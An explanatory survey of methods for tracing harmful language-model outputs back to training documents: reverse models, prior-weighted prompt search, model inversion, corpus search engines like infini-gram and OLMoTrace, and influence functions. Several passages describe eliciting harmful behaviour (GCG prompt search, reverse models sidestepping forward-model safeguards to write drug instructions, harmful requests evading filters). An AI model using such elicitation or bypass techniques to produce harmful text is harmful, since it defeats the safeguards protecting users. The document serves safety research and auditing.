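Before reverse models, researchers mostly looked for such contexts by optimisation. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) searched for input-output pairs with a chosen property, such as a non-toxic input beginning "Barack Obama" that a model continues with toxic text. To keep the inputs natural, they could add a term to the objective that rewards text to which the model assigns high probability.

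Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*, trained a 160-million-parameter reverse model and tested it on toxic statements. For each statement, they used the reverse model to search for a prefix after which a forward model, Pythia-160m, would give the statement a high probability. They used beam search, which builds several candidate prefixes at once and keeps the most promising. They compared this method with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that uses gradients to choose which tokens of a prompt to swap. The reverse model's prefixes gave the toxic statements a higher probability than GCG's did, and were also more likely to make Llama 2, a larger model from Meta, produce toxic text.

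The transfer to Llama 2 is encouraging for tracing, because a prefix that works on two separately trained models probably relies on patterns common in web text rather than a quirk of one model. Pfau and colleagues also stress that the method finds prompts in natural language, which a developer can read and look for in a corpus. But beam search selects the prefixes that work best, so the experiment shows that a reverse model is good at finding effective contexts, not that it produces each kind of context as often as the corpus does.

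Yin and colleagues trained much larger reverse models, called LEDOM, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on 435 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. They also trained forward models of the same design on the same data. Given the sentence "That is why Mike gave up his job and started his own business," LEDOM generated an earlier passage about a man who had worked hard at school, was the first graduate in his family, and had a good job that was not what he wanted. Tracing needs plausible earlier passages like this one, with details that the final sentence does not contain.

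LEDOM was weaker than the matching forward model at recalling facts and writing code. At 7 billion parameters, it scored 39% to the forward model's 57% on TriviaQA, a trivia test, and 1% to 13% on HumanEval, a programming test. Yin and colleagues note that these tests may understate its ability because the tasks suit forward generation. Still, I would trust the contexts it generates less for a technical manual than for a quarrel or a story.

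In another example, the supplied text congratulated the reader on having learned how to make drugs, and LEDOM generated a preceding context with detailed instructions for making a fictional one. The danger was in this context, since the final line was almost harmless. Yin and colleagues observe that safeguards built for forward models do not carry over to reverse generation, so a developer who samples contexts this way should treat them as potentially harmful.

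How closely a text identifies its context depends partly on their lengths. For a context X and a continuation Y, Yin and colleagues use the identity

H(Y | X) − H(X | Y) = H(Y) − H(X)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A long answer usually varies more than the short question before it, so the question is easier to recover from the answer than the answer is to predict from the question. A threat at the end of a long forum thread is the opposite case. Its eight words could follow an enormous variety of threads, and a developer would need many samples to see which kinds are common.

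### Why a search without P(context) returns gibberish

It might seem simpler to look for the context that makes the harmful text most likely. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, explain why this usually produces gibberish. They work with questions and answers, so the question q is the context and the answer a is the continuation. The usual search minimises

−log P(a | q)

This doesn't account for whether anyone would write q. The model they used has about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token strings, and hardly any are sentences. It saw almost nothing like the rest in training, so its predictions after them are erratic, and with that many strings, some will happen to make the answer more likely than any real question does.

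The remedy is to include the prior P(q), the probability of the question itself:

−log P(a | q) − log P(q)

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 after a meaningless string and 0.3 after a real question. The string scores higher under the first objective. If the model gives the string a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ and the question 10⁻¹², the question scores higher under the second objective by a factor of about 3 × 10³⁷. The string is more effective at producing the answer, but it is almost never the reason the answer appears in ordinary text.

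Minimising this objective would return only a single question. To sample from the posterior, Nando Tezoh and colleagues use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which starts with one question and repeatedly proposes a small edit. In their version, 60% of the proposals replace one or two tokens, 20% insert a token and 20% delete one. A language model suggests the new tokens. The algorithm accepts the edited question q′ with probability

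α = min(1, [π(q′) × Q(q | q′)] / [π(q) × Q(q′ | q)])

where π(q) = P(a | q) × P(q), and Q(q′ | q) is the probability of proposing q′ when the current question is q. An edit that raises π is always accepted if the reverse edit is equally likely to be proposed. If the edit makes π four times smaller, the algorithm accepts it one time in four. The base rate P(a) would appear above and below the fraction line, so it cancels and nobody has to calculate it. Over enough steps, the algorithm visits each question in proportion to its posterior probability.

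Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested this on 371 question and answer pairs from NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, with a version of Llama-3.2-1B that they had fine-tuned on such questions. A second copy, fine-tuned on reversed text, wrote the starting question. They measured two things:

- confidence, P(a | q), the probability of the answer after the recovered question;
- fluency, P(q), the probability of the question itself.

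The sampler produced the most fluent questions of the methods compared, and its confidence was slightly below that of the real questions. GCG without the prior had higher confidence than the real questions, but its prompts jumbled together code fragments and several languages. A language model judged which method's question would most naturally lead to the answer, and it chose the sampler's in 329 of 371 comparisons.

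The recovered questions are still rough. For the answer "Roger Federer", the real question was who had the most Wimbledon singles titles, but the sampler produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". This fairly represents the kind of text that precedes the answer, but it does not reconstruct the question.

Adding the prior was not enough. With the full objective, GCG still returned strings like "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" when it started from random tokens, but its results came close to the sampler's when it started from the reverse model's question, so much of the improvement may come from the reverse model. The sampler accepted only about 2% of its proposed edits, which Nando Tezoh and colleagues take as a sign that it started in a good region. It could also mean that the sampler rarely moved far from its first question. Runs with two kinds of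 proposal ended at similar probabilities, but both started from the reverse model, so this is weak evidence that the starting point didn't matter.

The experiment tested one small model on short factual questions and included no harmful text. Its success rates may not apply to harmful text, because a threat could follow many subjects, while a factual answer narrows down the subject of its question. The argument for including the prior applies in both cases.

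### Inverting a corpus and inverting a model

The posterior from Bayes' rule depends on whether its probabilities come from a corpus or from a particular model. Samples from a reverse model trained on a corpus estimate what precedes a harmful line in that corpus. Other methods invert a particular model to estimate which contexts would lead it to write the line.

A reverse model of the corpus and a language model's own posterior over contexts should nearly agree if the language model has only been pretrained and has learned the corpus well. Post-training can make them differ. In the corpus, "I know what time you leave for work" may mostly follow quarrels and crime scenes. An assistant trained to stay polite might never write it after a quarrel, but might write it when a personnel manager asks for examples of harassing messages. A reverse model of the corpus would not reflect this change, and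 the assistant's posterior would reveal little about the quarrels in its training data.

Suhail and colleagues inverted a model with a method called previous-token prediction. They had the target model continue each token in its vocabulary, for up to 256 tokens in the main experiments, then reversed these sequences and trained a new model on them from scratch. They left natural text out of this stage so that the reverse model would learn to predict prompts from the target model's behaviour rather than from the dataset. Afterwards, they briefly fine-tuned it on 400 real prompts with the target's responses. To check a recovered prompt, they gave it to the target model and compared the new response with the original.

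On 100 held-out prompts, the exact-match score was 65% for the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, and 35% for the base version. Suhail and colleagues define exact match as recovering the identical prompt, but their results for responses from Llama 2 don't fit that definition. Exact match was 17% and token overlap was 12%, yet identical prompts overlap completely, so overlap should be at least as high as exact match. The exact-match score is more likely the share of tokens in the right place. The recovered prompts reproduced much of the target's behaviour, with an exact-match score of 62% for the new responses.

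This method starts once from every token in the vocabulary, so its prior gives a rare symbol as much weight as "The", even though the two aren't equally common in a corpus or in what users write. The fine-tuning prompts probably correct some of this, but how often a context is sampled isn't a reliable estimate of how often it appears in the training documents.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models they call investigators to propose prompts for a chosen output. An investigator first learns from prompts paired with a target model's responses, and further training then rewards prompts that make the desired output likely. For a target model m, a prompt x and an output y, the objective for the investigator p is to maximise

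E[log m(y | x)] + β₁ H(p) − β₂ H(p, m)

The first term rewards prompts that work. The second, the investigator's entropy, rewards variety. The third is a cross-entropy that penalises prompts the target model finds improbable, so it supplies the prior. With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the objective for a given y equals

log m(y) − KL(p(x | y) ‖ m(x | y))

KL measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are the same. Since log m(y) does not depend on the investigator, the best possible investigator samples from m(x | y), the target model's own posterior. If both weights are below 1, the optimum is proportional to m(x) × m(y | x)^(1/β), which over-represents prompts that are especially likely to produce y. That suits a search for failures, but it would distort estimates of how often each kind of context occurs.

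| Work | What the inversion learns from | What the samples describe |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 435 billion tokens of documents | The corpus |
| Suhail and colleagues | One model's generated text and responses | The model |
| Li and colleagues | One model's responses and probabilities | The model |
| Nando Tezoh and colleagues | Factual questions and the probabilities of a model fine-tuned on them | The fine-tuned model |

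For tracing, the corpus is the more direct object of study, provided that the reverse model was trained on the same documents as the model under investigation. LEDOM's samples reflect its own corpus, so they would be informative about another model only to the extent that the two models' corpora are similar.

Neither approach identifies a specific training document, because a sampled context is new text, usually assembled from patterns in many documents. Even a sample that repeats known material may not be traceable to a single document. Given "Now I become death, the destroyer of worlds", LEDOM generated a passage about J. Robert Oppenheimer recalling the Bhagavad Gita after the first atomic test, a story that appears in similar words on many pages.

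The sample may also differ from the context that actually came before. *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to improve a safety filter. Some harmful requests get past a filter because of how the user words them. A reverse model takes the response and generates plainer questions that could have led to it, and the filter checks those too. These questions are useful because they are typical, whether or not they match what the user typed. At its most sensitive setting, one reverse model caught 9 of 11 harmful requests that the filter had missed, but it also blocked 8% of a set of easy, safe questions.

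### From sampled contexts to search queries

To find actual documents, a developer has to turn the samples into something a search system can use. One way is as follows:

1. Sample perhaps 1,000 contexts for the harmful text from a reverse model of the corpus, and score them with the forward model.
2. Convert each context into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and group nearby contexts into clusters.
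3. Do the same with randomly chosen passages from the corpus, and compare how often each cluster occurs in the two sets.
4. Turn each cluster into queries. Distinctive phrases suit a keyword search, and whole sampled passages suit a search by embedding.

The share of samples that fall in a cluster estimates the cluster's posterior probability. Dividing that share by the cluster's share of the random passages gives its lift. If 310 of 1,000 samples are neighbourhood quarrels, the posterior is about 31%, with a margin of error of three percentage points. A kind of context that never appears in the samples could still account for up to about 0.3% of cases. These margins cover only sampling error, and errors in the reverse model could be much larger.

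Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, came closest to carrying out this plan. They began with 38,472 pairs of messages and replies from conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. For each message, they sampled ten replies from each of three dialogue models and used automatic classifiers to calculate the share that were unsafe. They then fine-tuned a model to write a message from its reply. This reversed the order of the turns, but the model still generated the tokens of each message in their normal order.

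The resulting collection has 122,692 contexts in 12 categories. More toxic messages generally drew unsafe replies more often. However, all three models gave unsafe replies less often to messages containing insults than to messages containing threats, even though the messages containing insults were more toxic.

Zhang and colleagues also grouped the contexts into 100 clusters, using two kinds of embedding. One based on individual words grouped questions beginning "Do you", while one based on sentence meaning grouped messages about killing. A developer looking for documents on a subject would want the embedding based on meaning, but the one based on words might reveal a phrase that tends to come before harmful text.

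One experiment favoured contexts with high lift, defined as P(context | reply) / P(context). The share of unsafe replies rose from 63% to 73%, but the contexts became less fluent. Their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 26 to 31. This is a milder form of the problem in BayesPrompt. Dividing by P(context) favours contexts that are effective but unusual, so lift is better applied to whole clusters than used to generate individual contexts.

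Finally, they retrained one of the dialogue models to change the subject in response to such messages. On a test set balanced between risky and less risky messages, the share of unsafe replies fell from 47.5% to 17.4%. Training on less risky messages instead reduced it to 20.7%, so most of the improvement did not depend on finding the riskiest contexts. They added new examples of good behaviour but did not identify the training documents behind the unsafe replies.

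Results from Yerram and colleagues, who used language models to rank passages, give the search step some support. On a medical collection of about 3,600 documents, they compared scoring each document given the query against scoring the query given each document. Ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 4 when scoring the documents and 43 when scoring the query with a token-reversed model. An ordinary model with a suitable prompt reached 48, so the gain came from scoring the short text given the long one, not from reversing the tokens. Ngo and colleagues scored their trigger phrases in the same direction.

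A long or unusual document has a tiny probability after any text, however relevant it is, which is a reason not to have a reverse model score every document given the harmful text. Sampled contexts are more useful as queries for building a shortlist. A forward model can then rank the shortlisted documents by how likely each one makes the harmful text.

No published study appears to have tested the whole process of training a reverse model on a corpus, clustering the contexts it generates, turning the clusters into search queries, retrieving real documents, and testing those documents by retraining. An open corpus such as the one behind Olmo 3 would make the experiment possible. The most important baseline would be a search that uses only the harmful text as its query, because a reverse model is worth the extra work only if its contexts lead to documents that the simpler search would miss.

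## Searching the training corpus for matching passages

The most direct way to trace a harmful text back to training documents is to search the corpus for that text. Scanning trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so a search engine has to sort the corpus in advance.

### Exact search with a suffix array

A suffix array lists every position in a text, in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Take a corpus of one sentence, "you will pay or he will pay". It has seven suffixes, each running from one of the words to the end of the sentence:

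| Rank | Starts at word | Suffix | Word before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | he will pay | or |
| 2 | 4 | or he will pay | pay |
| 3 | 7 | pay | will |
| 4 | 3 | pay or he will pay | will |
| 5 | 6 | will pay | he |
| 6 | 2 | will pay or he will pay | you |
| 7 | 1 | you will pay or he will pay | (none) |

The suffix array is the column of starting positions: 5, 4, 7, 3, 6, 2, 1. To find "will pay", the engine compares it with the middle row, "pay or he will pay". Since "will" comes after "pay" alphabetically, the engine discards the top four rows and keeps halving what remains until it has the first and last matching rows. Sorting puts all the matches next to each other, here at ranks 5 and 6, so the phrase occurs twice. Searching a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes only about 40 halvings.

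The words before the two matches are "he" and "you", so each has a probability of one half. In general, for a context c directly before a phrase h,

P(c | h) = count(c followed by h) / count(h)

This method infers backward from h to c by counting. Dividing both counts by the number of positions in the corpus gives P(c and h) and P(h), and their ratio is P(c | h), the posterior from Bayes' rule. The calculation requires no model and is exact for the corpus itself.

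Counting stops working when either the context or the phrase gets long. Few documents share the same fifty words before a phrase, so almost every long context occurs once and gets the same posterior as the others. The result is a list of documents that a person or a classifier still has to sort into kinds. If the phrase never appears in the corpus, both counts are zero and the formula is undefined.

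Even in ordinary writing, most long phrases do not appear in a large corpus. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) compared held-out human-written documents with a corpus of 360 billion tokens. At each token, they looked for the longest run of preceding text that also occurred in the corpus. The median length of these runs was six tokens.

When a context doesn't occur in the corpus, the infini-gram engine drops its earliest words until the rest does, then counts which token comes next. Backward inference drops the last words of the continuation instead, because the first words are closest to the context. "I know what time you leave for work" might shrink to "I know what time you", which a parent could say to a teenager who came home late. The shorter phrase has plenty of matches, but few of them are related to threats.

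Infini-gram stores two bytes for each token and five for its place in the suffix array. The index can stay on disk, and counting a phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The original release covered 5 trillion tokens from four open corpora.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller index, the FM-index, adapted from genetics research. It stores a compressed copy of the last column of the table above and a sample of the positions, and rebuilds the text from them by stepping backwards. The index works on bytes, so the column holds the preceding byte instead of the preceding word. It takes up 0.44 times as much space as the corpus, compared with about six times for infini-gram, but searches are slower. Counting a short phrase can take 0.4 seconds, and a query of 1,000 bytes can take 8 to 25 seconds. According to the conference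 version of the paper (2025), one machine indexed 83 terabytes of web text in 99 days.

### OLMoTrace

A model's response is usually new as a whole but contains many short pieces that occur in the corpus. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a system on infini-gram that finds these pieces and shows the documents around them. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a predecessor of Olmo 3, it searches all the training data: 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, mid-training and post-training. It has five steps:

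1. Find the maximal matching spans. These are runs of tokens that occur word for word in the training data, contain no full stop or line break except at the end, do not begin or end partway through a word, and do not lie inside a longer run that also qualifies.
2. Keep the rarest spans, one for every 20 tokens of the response. Rarity is the product of the frequencies of the span's tokens.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more.
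4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the response together as the query.

Trying every possible span would make the first step slow, so the engine looks up the whole remainder of the response from each starting token and finds where that text would fall in the sorted list. The longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries, so one lookup per starting token is enough. In the one-sentence corpus, "will pay him back" would fall between ranks 5 and 6, and both entries share the words "will pay" with it.

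Ranking spans by rarity favours unusual words as well as length. If two tokens each make up one in 100,000 of the corpus, the product of their frequencies is 10⁻¹⁰, so a span of those two ranks as rarer than a span of three tokens that each make up one in 100 (10⁻⁶). Liu and colleagues first ranked spans by length alone and found that this retrieved less relevant documents.

The merging step can mislead a reader. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the union of two overlapping spans may not occur anywhere in the corpus, so its open re-implementation, SimpleTrace, merges spans only if the corpus contains the combined text.

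Liu and colleagues tested OLMoTrace on 98 conversations with responses averaging 458 tokens. The first three steps, which take most of the time, took 4.46 seconds on a machine without graphics processors. GPT-4o scored the documents' relevance from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match). In an earlier comparison, its scores mostly agreed with a human expert's (correlation 0.73). The first document averaged 1.82, and the top five averaged 1.50. About 45% of the top five scored 0 or 1, meaning they were on another topic, on a broader one, or too vague to judge.

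These scores measure whether a document is on the right subject, not whether it affected the response. Liu and colleagues warn that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output, or as evidence for what it says. They use the heuristic that documents with overlapping text are likely to be influential, but the evaluation doesn't test this assumption.

Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, described the tool less cautiously when it released Olmo 3 with OLMoTrace in November 2025. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, quotes its statement that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". Willison, a software developer, asked the model for his own conference biography, and it wrongly named him as a co-founder of the company Cohere. None of the documents that OLMoTrace highlighted had anything to do with him. One matched the phrase "societal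 implications of technology, emphasizing the", which could come from almost any biography in the industry and does not explain the false claim.

Matching can also reveal little about where a harmful judgement came from. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral decisions by OLMo-2-32B and found little copied text. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% in the decision. The decision field is presumably short, which would explain much of the difference but also leaves little text to match in the part of the output that contains the harm.

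Small changes in wording also break exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token fragments, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. Each new name split a long match into short ones that many files share. Changing the names and places in a copied threat would probably have the same effect.

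OLMoTrace does not seem to have a direct successor. Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still describe it as the way to trace outputs by matching text, and the new round of releases Ai2 announced on 30 November 2026 did not include a replacement. Its underlying engine, infini-gram, is still in use. Ai2 (2026) reports that Tuhin Chakrabarty's group at Stony Brook University uses it to trace distinctive phrases in books flagged as AI-written.

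*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine that combines a suffix array with word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words of similar meaning. The engine finds near matches, with some words replaced, added or left out. For example, a search for "I know what time you leave for work" could also bring up "I know what time she leaves for school". It builds candidates one word at a time and drops any that do not occur in the corpus, which keeps their number manageable. On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of such searches finished within 0.28 seconds. The engine is faster and more flexible than infini-gram but needs no less storage, with an index of 21.6 terabytes for that corpus.

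### Keyword ranking and embedding search

BM25 ignores word order and scores a document by the query words it contains. For a query q and a document d, a common version of the score is

score(q, d) = Σ idf(t) × f / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length of d / average length))

summed over the query words t. Here f is the number of times t occurs in the document, and k and b are constants, often 1.2 and 0.75. The weight of a word is

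idf(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of documents and n the number that contain t. A word that occurs in one document in 1,000 has a weight of about 6.9, ten times that of a word that occurs in half of them. Repetition has diminishing returns. In a document of average length, ten occurrences count for about twice as much as one. The length term stops long documents from winning merely because they contain more words.

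This works well for a recipe for poison, which contains rare chemical names, but badly for "I know what time you leave for work", where every word is common. The highest weights would probably go to "leave" and "work", and the top results might be company policies on parental leave.

Short outputs are even harder to trace. *DebugLM* (2026) tested whether several methods could identify which of a model's training datasets a response came from. On WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, BM25 never identified the correct dataset.

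Embedding search compares meanings instead of words. A separate model converts each passage into an embedding in advance, and the engine returns the passages whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the query's. It could match the threat with "your car pulls out at 7:40, I've watched it", though they share almost no words. It could also return a police leaflet on stalking, because an embedding captures the subject of a text better than the writer's attitude to it.

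| Search | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix array | The exact phrase | The phrase with one word changed |
| SoftMatcha 2 | The phrase with a few changes | The same idea in a different sentence |
| BM25 | The same distinctive words in any order | The same idea in different words |
| Embeddings | Similar subjects and situations | Differences of wording and attitude |

In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) suggest that systems like OLMoTrace leave out embeddings because they require too much computation. The amount is substantial but not prohibitive. An embedding model with 100 million parameters would need roughly 10²¹ operations to read 4.6 trillion tokens, a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a 32-billion-parameter model on them.

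### Documents that state a fact and documents that influence the answer

Researchers have mostly tested these searches on facts, because they can label the sentences that state a fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the MT5 model on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. They focused on facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and tested how well each method found the sentences that state them. They scored the methods by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, so a score of 1 means that a correct sentence always came first.

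BM25, which has no access to the model, scored 0.78. The best gradient-based method scored 0.62, or 0.68 when combined with the model's own embeddings. The comparison favoured the gradient methods, because they had to rank only a few hundred candidates per fact and all the correct sentences were among them.

BM25's advantage depended on shared words. Akyürek and colleagues also invented facts about entities with names like "entity-4", wrote some of the names with Roman numerals, and reworded the relations between them. On these facts, BM25 scored 0.88 and the gradient method a perfect 1. The invented facts also helped the gradient method because the model had not learned them in pretraining. When a model has already partly learned a fact, fine-tuning on a sentence that states it produces a small gradient and changes the model little.

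Both tests count a sentence as correct if it states the fact. Chang and colleagues, who also measured influence with one extra training step, searched their model's full pretraining corpus, 365 million passages from the web, as well as the Wikipedia sentences. The results for the full corpus were:

| Method | Finding passages that state the fact (mean reciprocal rank) | Average rise in the probability of the answer |
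|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.69 | 0.83 points |
| Embeddings | 0.64 | 0.54 points |
| Gradient-based | 0.34 | 2.11 points |

The passages from the gradient-based method had more than twice the effect of those from BM25, although the method was only half as good at finding statements of the fact. BM25's errors in picking sentences don't fully explain the gap. In the Wikipedia test, even sentences that the dataset labels as stating the fact raised the probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the gradient method's choices.

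Some of the influential passages could plausibly have helped the model make a good guess. For a question about the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For a question about the city where a man named Alemayehu Shumye died, it was a biography of a professor with the same first name, and the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. Other passages look like errors, such as the top passage for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded, which was an advertisement for a podcast about games and comics.

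Training a finished model for one extra step on a passage measures what more training on that passage would do. It can't show what the model would have known without the passage, because if the model learned a fact from it early on, training on it again may have no further effect.

Anders and colleagues ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts, using both BM25 and EK-FAC, a gradient-based estimate of influence. For OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, about a hundred times the overlap expected by chance. Anders and colleagues recommend searching with BM25 first and using EK-FAC only to rerank the results, because EK-FAC took about an hour per prompt on 16 GPUs.

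Reranking only BM25's top 1,000 documents saves work, but it would miss most of the 100 most influential documents, since only 28% of them were in that top 1,000.

None of these experiments used harmful text, so applying their results to harmful continuations is an inference. BM25 is a good first method for tracing instructions for making a poison, because they depend on documents that state the facts. For a threat, the counterpart of the Amsterdam recording credit might be a thread that shows how quickly quarrels turn personal but contains no threat. A search for the threat would miss that thread, and missing such documents could matter more when tracing a tendency to threaten than when tracing a fact.

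### From one threat to a shortlist

Suppose a model continues a quarrel on a neighbourhood forum with "I know what time you leave for work", and an exact search finds that line 12 times in the training corpus. Eight of the matches are copies of one news agency report about a harassment trial, two are in thrillers, one is on a legal advice page and one is in a forum thread.

If the developer classifies each match by the text before the line, news reports have a posterior of 8/12, or 67%. If the developer merges the eight copies of the same report, the posterior falls to 1/5, or 20%. The 67% figure better describes what the model read, because it trained on all eight copies, while the 20% figure is a better guide to how often separate writers put the line in that setting.

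The developer then runs a BM25 search for the line together with the forum thread, and an embedding search with contexts sampled from a reverse language model. The shortlist might look like this:

| Passage | Found by | Contains the threat | Resembles the forum quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report of the trial | Exact search, BM25, embeddings | Quoted | In subject only |
| Stalker's phone call in a thriller | Exact search | Yes | No |
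| Forum thread with the same line | Exact search, embeddings | Yes | Yes |
| Quarrel with "your car pulls out at 7:40" | Embeddings | Reworded | Yes |
| Fence quarrel that a moderator closed | Embeddings | No | Yes |
| Company policy on parental leave | BM25 | No | No |

The policy on parental leave is easy to dismiss. The news report is also not the source, though it looks more convincing because it contains the exact words, describes a dispute between neighbours and comes up in all three searches. It introduces the line with "The court heard that one message read", whereas the model wrote the line as the next post in a quarrel.

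The one-step test from Chang and colleagues is a check that takes little compute. The developer takes one training step on the report, measures the probability of the threat after the original forum thread, and restores the model before trying the next passage. If the reworded quarrel raises the probability from 0.00010 to 0.00013 and the report leaves it unchanged, the quarrel should rank above the report, even though it doesn't contain the line. If the report raises the probability just as much, the report was not a false lead.

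Reordering the candidates cannot add a document that every search missed, such as a post-training file of cheerful role-play exercises. But post-training data is often small. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct it was 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the total, so a developer can search the pretraining corpus for candidates and still have enough compute to score far more of the post-training data directly with gradients.

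## How influence functions estimate what a document changed in the model

An influence function uses gradients to estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training document had slightly more or less weight. The classical version needs only the trained model and the documents, so a developer can score each document without retraining the model. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

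### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N documents:

J(θ) = (1/N) × Σ L(z, θ), summed over every document z

Suppose that training has reached the minimum. The gradient ∇J(θ) is then zero, because no small step lowers the loss. If one document z gets a little extra weight ε, the quantity to minimise becomes J + εL(z), and its minimum lies at slightly different parameters, θ + Δ. The gradient must be zero there too:

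∇J(θ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ + Δ) = 0

For a small shift, the first term is approximately HΔ. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J, and it measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. In the second term the shift hardly matters, because ε is already small. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ) ≈ 0, so

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A behaviour f changes by its own gradient times this shift. Dividing by ε gives the influence of the document:

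influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Adding a second copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N, and removing it to ε = −1/N. The formula has three factors:

- The behaviour gradient, ∇f, is the rate at which the behaviour changes with each parameter. For the forum quarrel, f could be the log-probability of "I know what time you leave for work" after the thread.
- The example gradient, ∇L(z, θ), gives the direction in which training on the document pushes the parameters, once its sign is reversed.
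- The inverse curvature, H⁻¹, determines how far the parameters give way. If the loss has a curvature of 100 along one parameter and 1 along another, the same push moves the second parameter a hundred times as far, because the other documents do less to hold it in place.

Measuring a tendency to threaten people requires a broader f than the probability of one line. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), an open-source attribution library from EleutherAI, describes a way to build one. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, which form the query set, the sample outputs that represent the behaviour. Another model scores each reply for how strongly it shows the behaviour. The behaviour gradient is the sum of the gradients of the replies' log-probabilities, each weighted by how far that reply's score is above or below the group's average.

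### The mean of four numbers

A simple case has one parameter, θ, which estimates the centre of four training examples, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. If the loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)², the average loss is lowest at the mean, θ = 4. The behaviour is θ itself, so its gradient is 1. The curvature is also 1. The example gradient for 10 is −(10 − 4) = −6.

The influence of 10 is therefore −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6. Removing 10 means setting ε = −1/4, so the formula predicts a shift of −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true shift is −2.

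The two differ because the formula extends a straight line from the point where all four numbers have full weight. The exact shift for an extra weight ε is 6ε / (1 + ε), and the formula keeps only 6ε. Removing 10 leaves three quarters of the total weight, so the curvature also falls to 0.75. Dividing by this lower curvature gives the exact shift, −1.5 / 0.75 = −2.

With a million numbers instead of four, this error would be about one part in a million. It is negligible when a developer removes a single document from a large corpus, but serious when they remove a large share of the data.

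### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

The Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. It can also have negative or zero curvature in some directions, since developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced H with G + λI in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that treats the model's outputs as linear functions of its parameters and never has negative curvature. The damping term λI adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction, so no direction is completely flat.

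They approximated G with EK-FAC, which stands for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature:

1. Treat each layer of the model separately and ignore the curvature between layers.
2. Run the model on sample text, draw next tokens from its own predictions, and compute the gradients for those tokens. Record each layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs.
3. Average the products of the inputs with one another into a matrix A, and do the same for the output gradients to get a matrix S. Assume that inputs and output gradients are independent. The layer's curvature is then the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, a large matrix that contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S.
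4. Find the eigenvectors of A and S, which combine into a set of directions for the layer's weights. The approximation treats the curvature along each direction as separate from the rest.
5. Measure the average squared gradient along each direction, and use it in place of the value that A and S imply. This is the eigenvalue correction, and it repairs part of the damage from the independence assumption.
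6. To multiply a behaviour gradient by the inverse, express it in these directions, divide each component by its curvature plus λ, and convert the result back.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its exact curvature would fill a table of 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores 21 million numbers instead: 1 million for the eigenvectors of A, 16 million for those of S and 4 million for the corrected curvatures. This is still about five times the number of weights.

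The first five steps happen once per model, and the last happens once per behaviour. After that, scoring a document means computing its gradient and taking a dot product. LiSSA, an older method, is about as accurate but has to approximate the inverse again for every behaviour, often over thousands of iterations.

### How Grosse and colleagues scaled influence functions to 52 billion parameters

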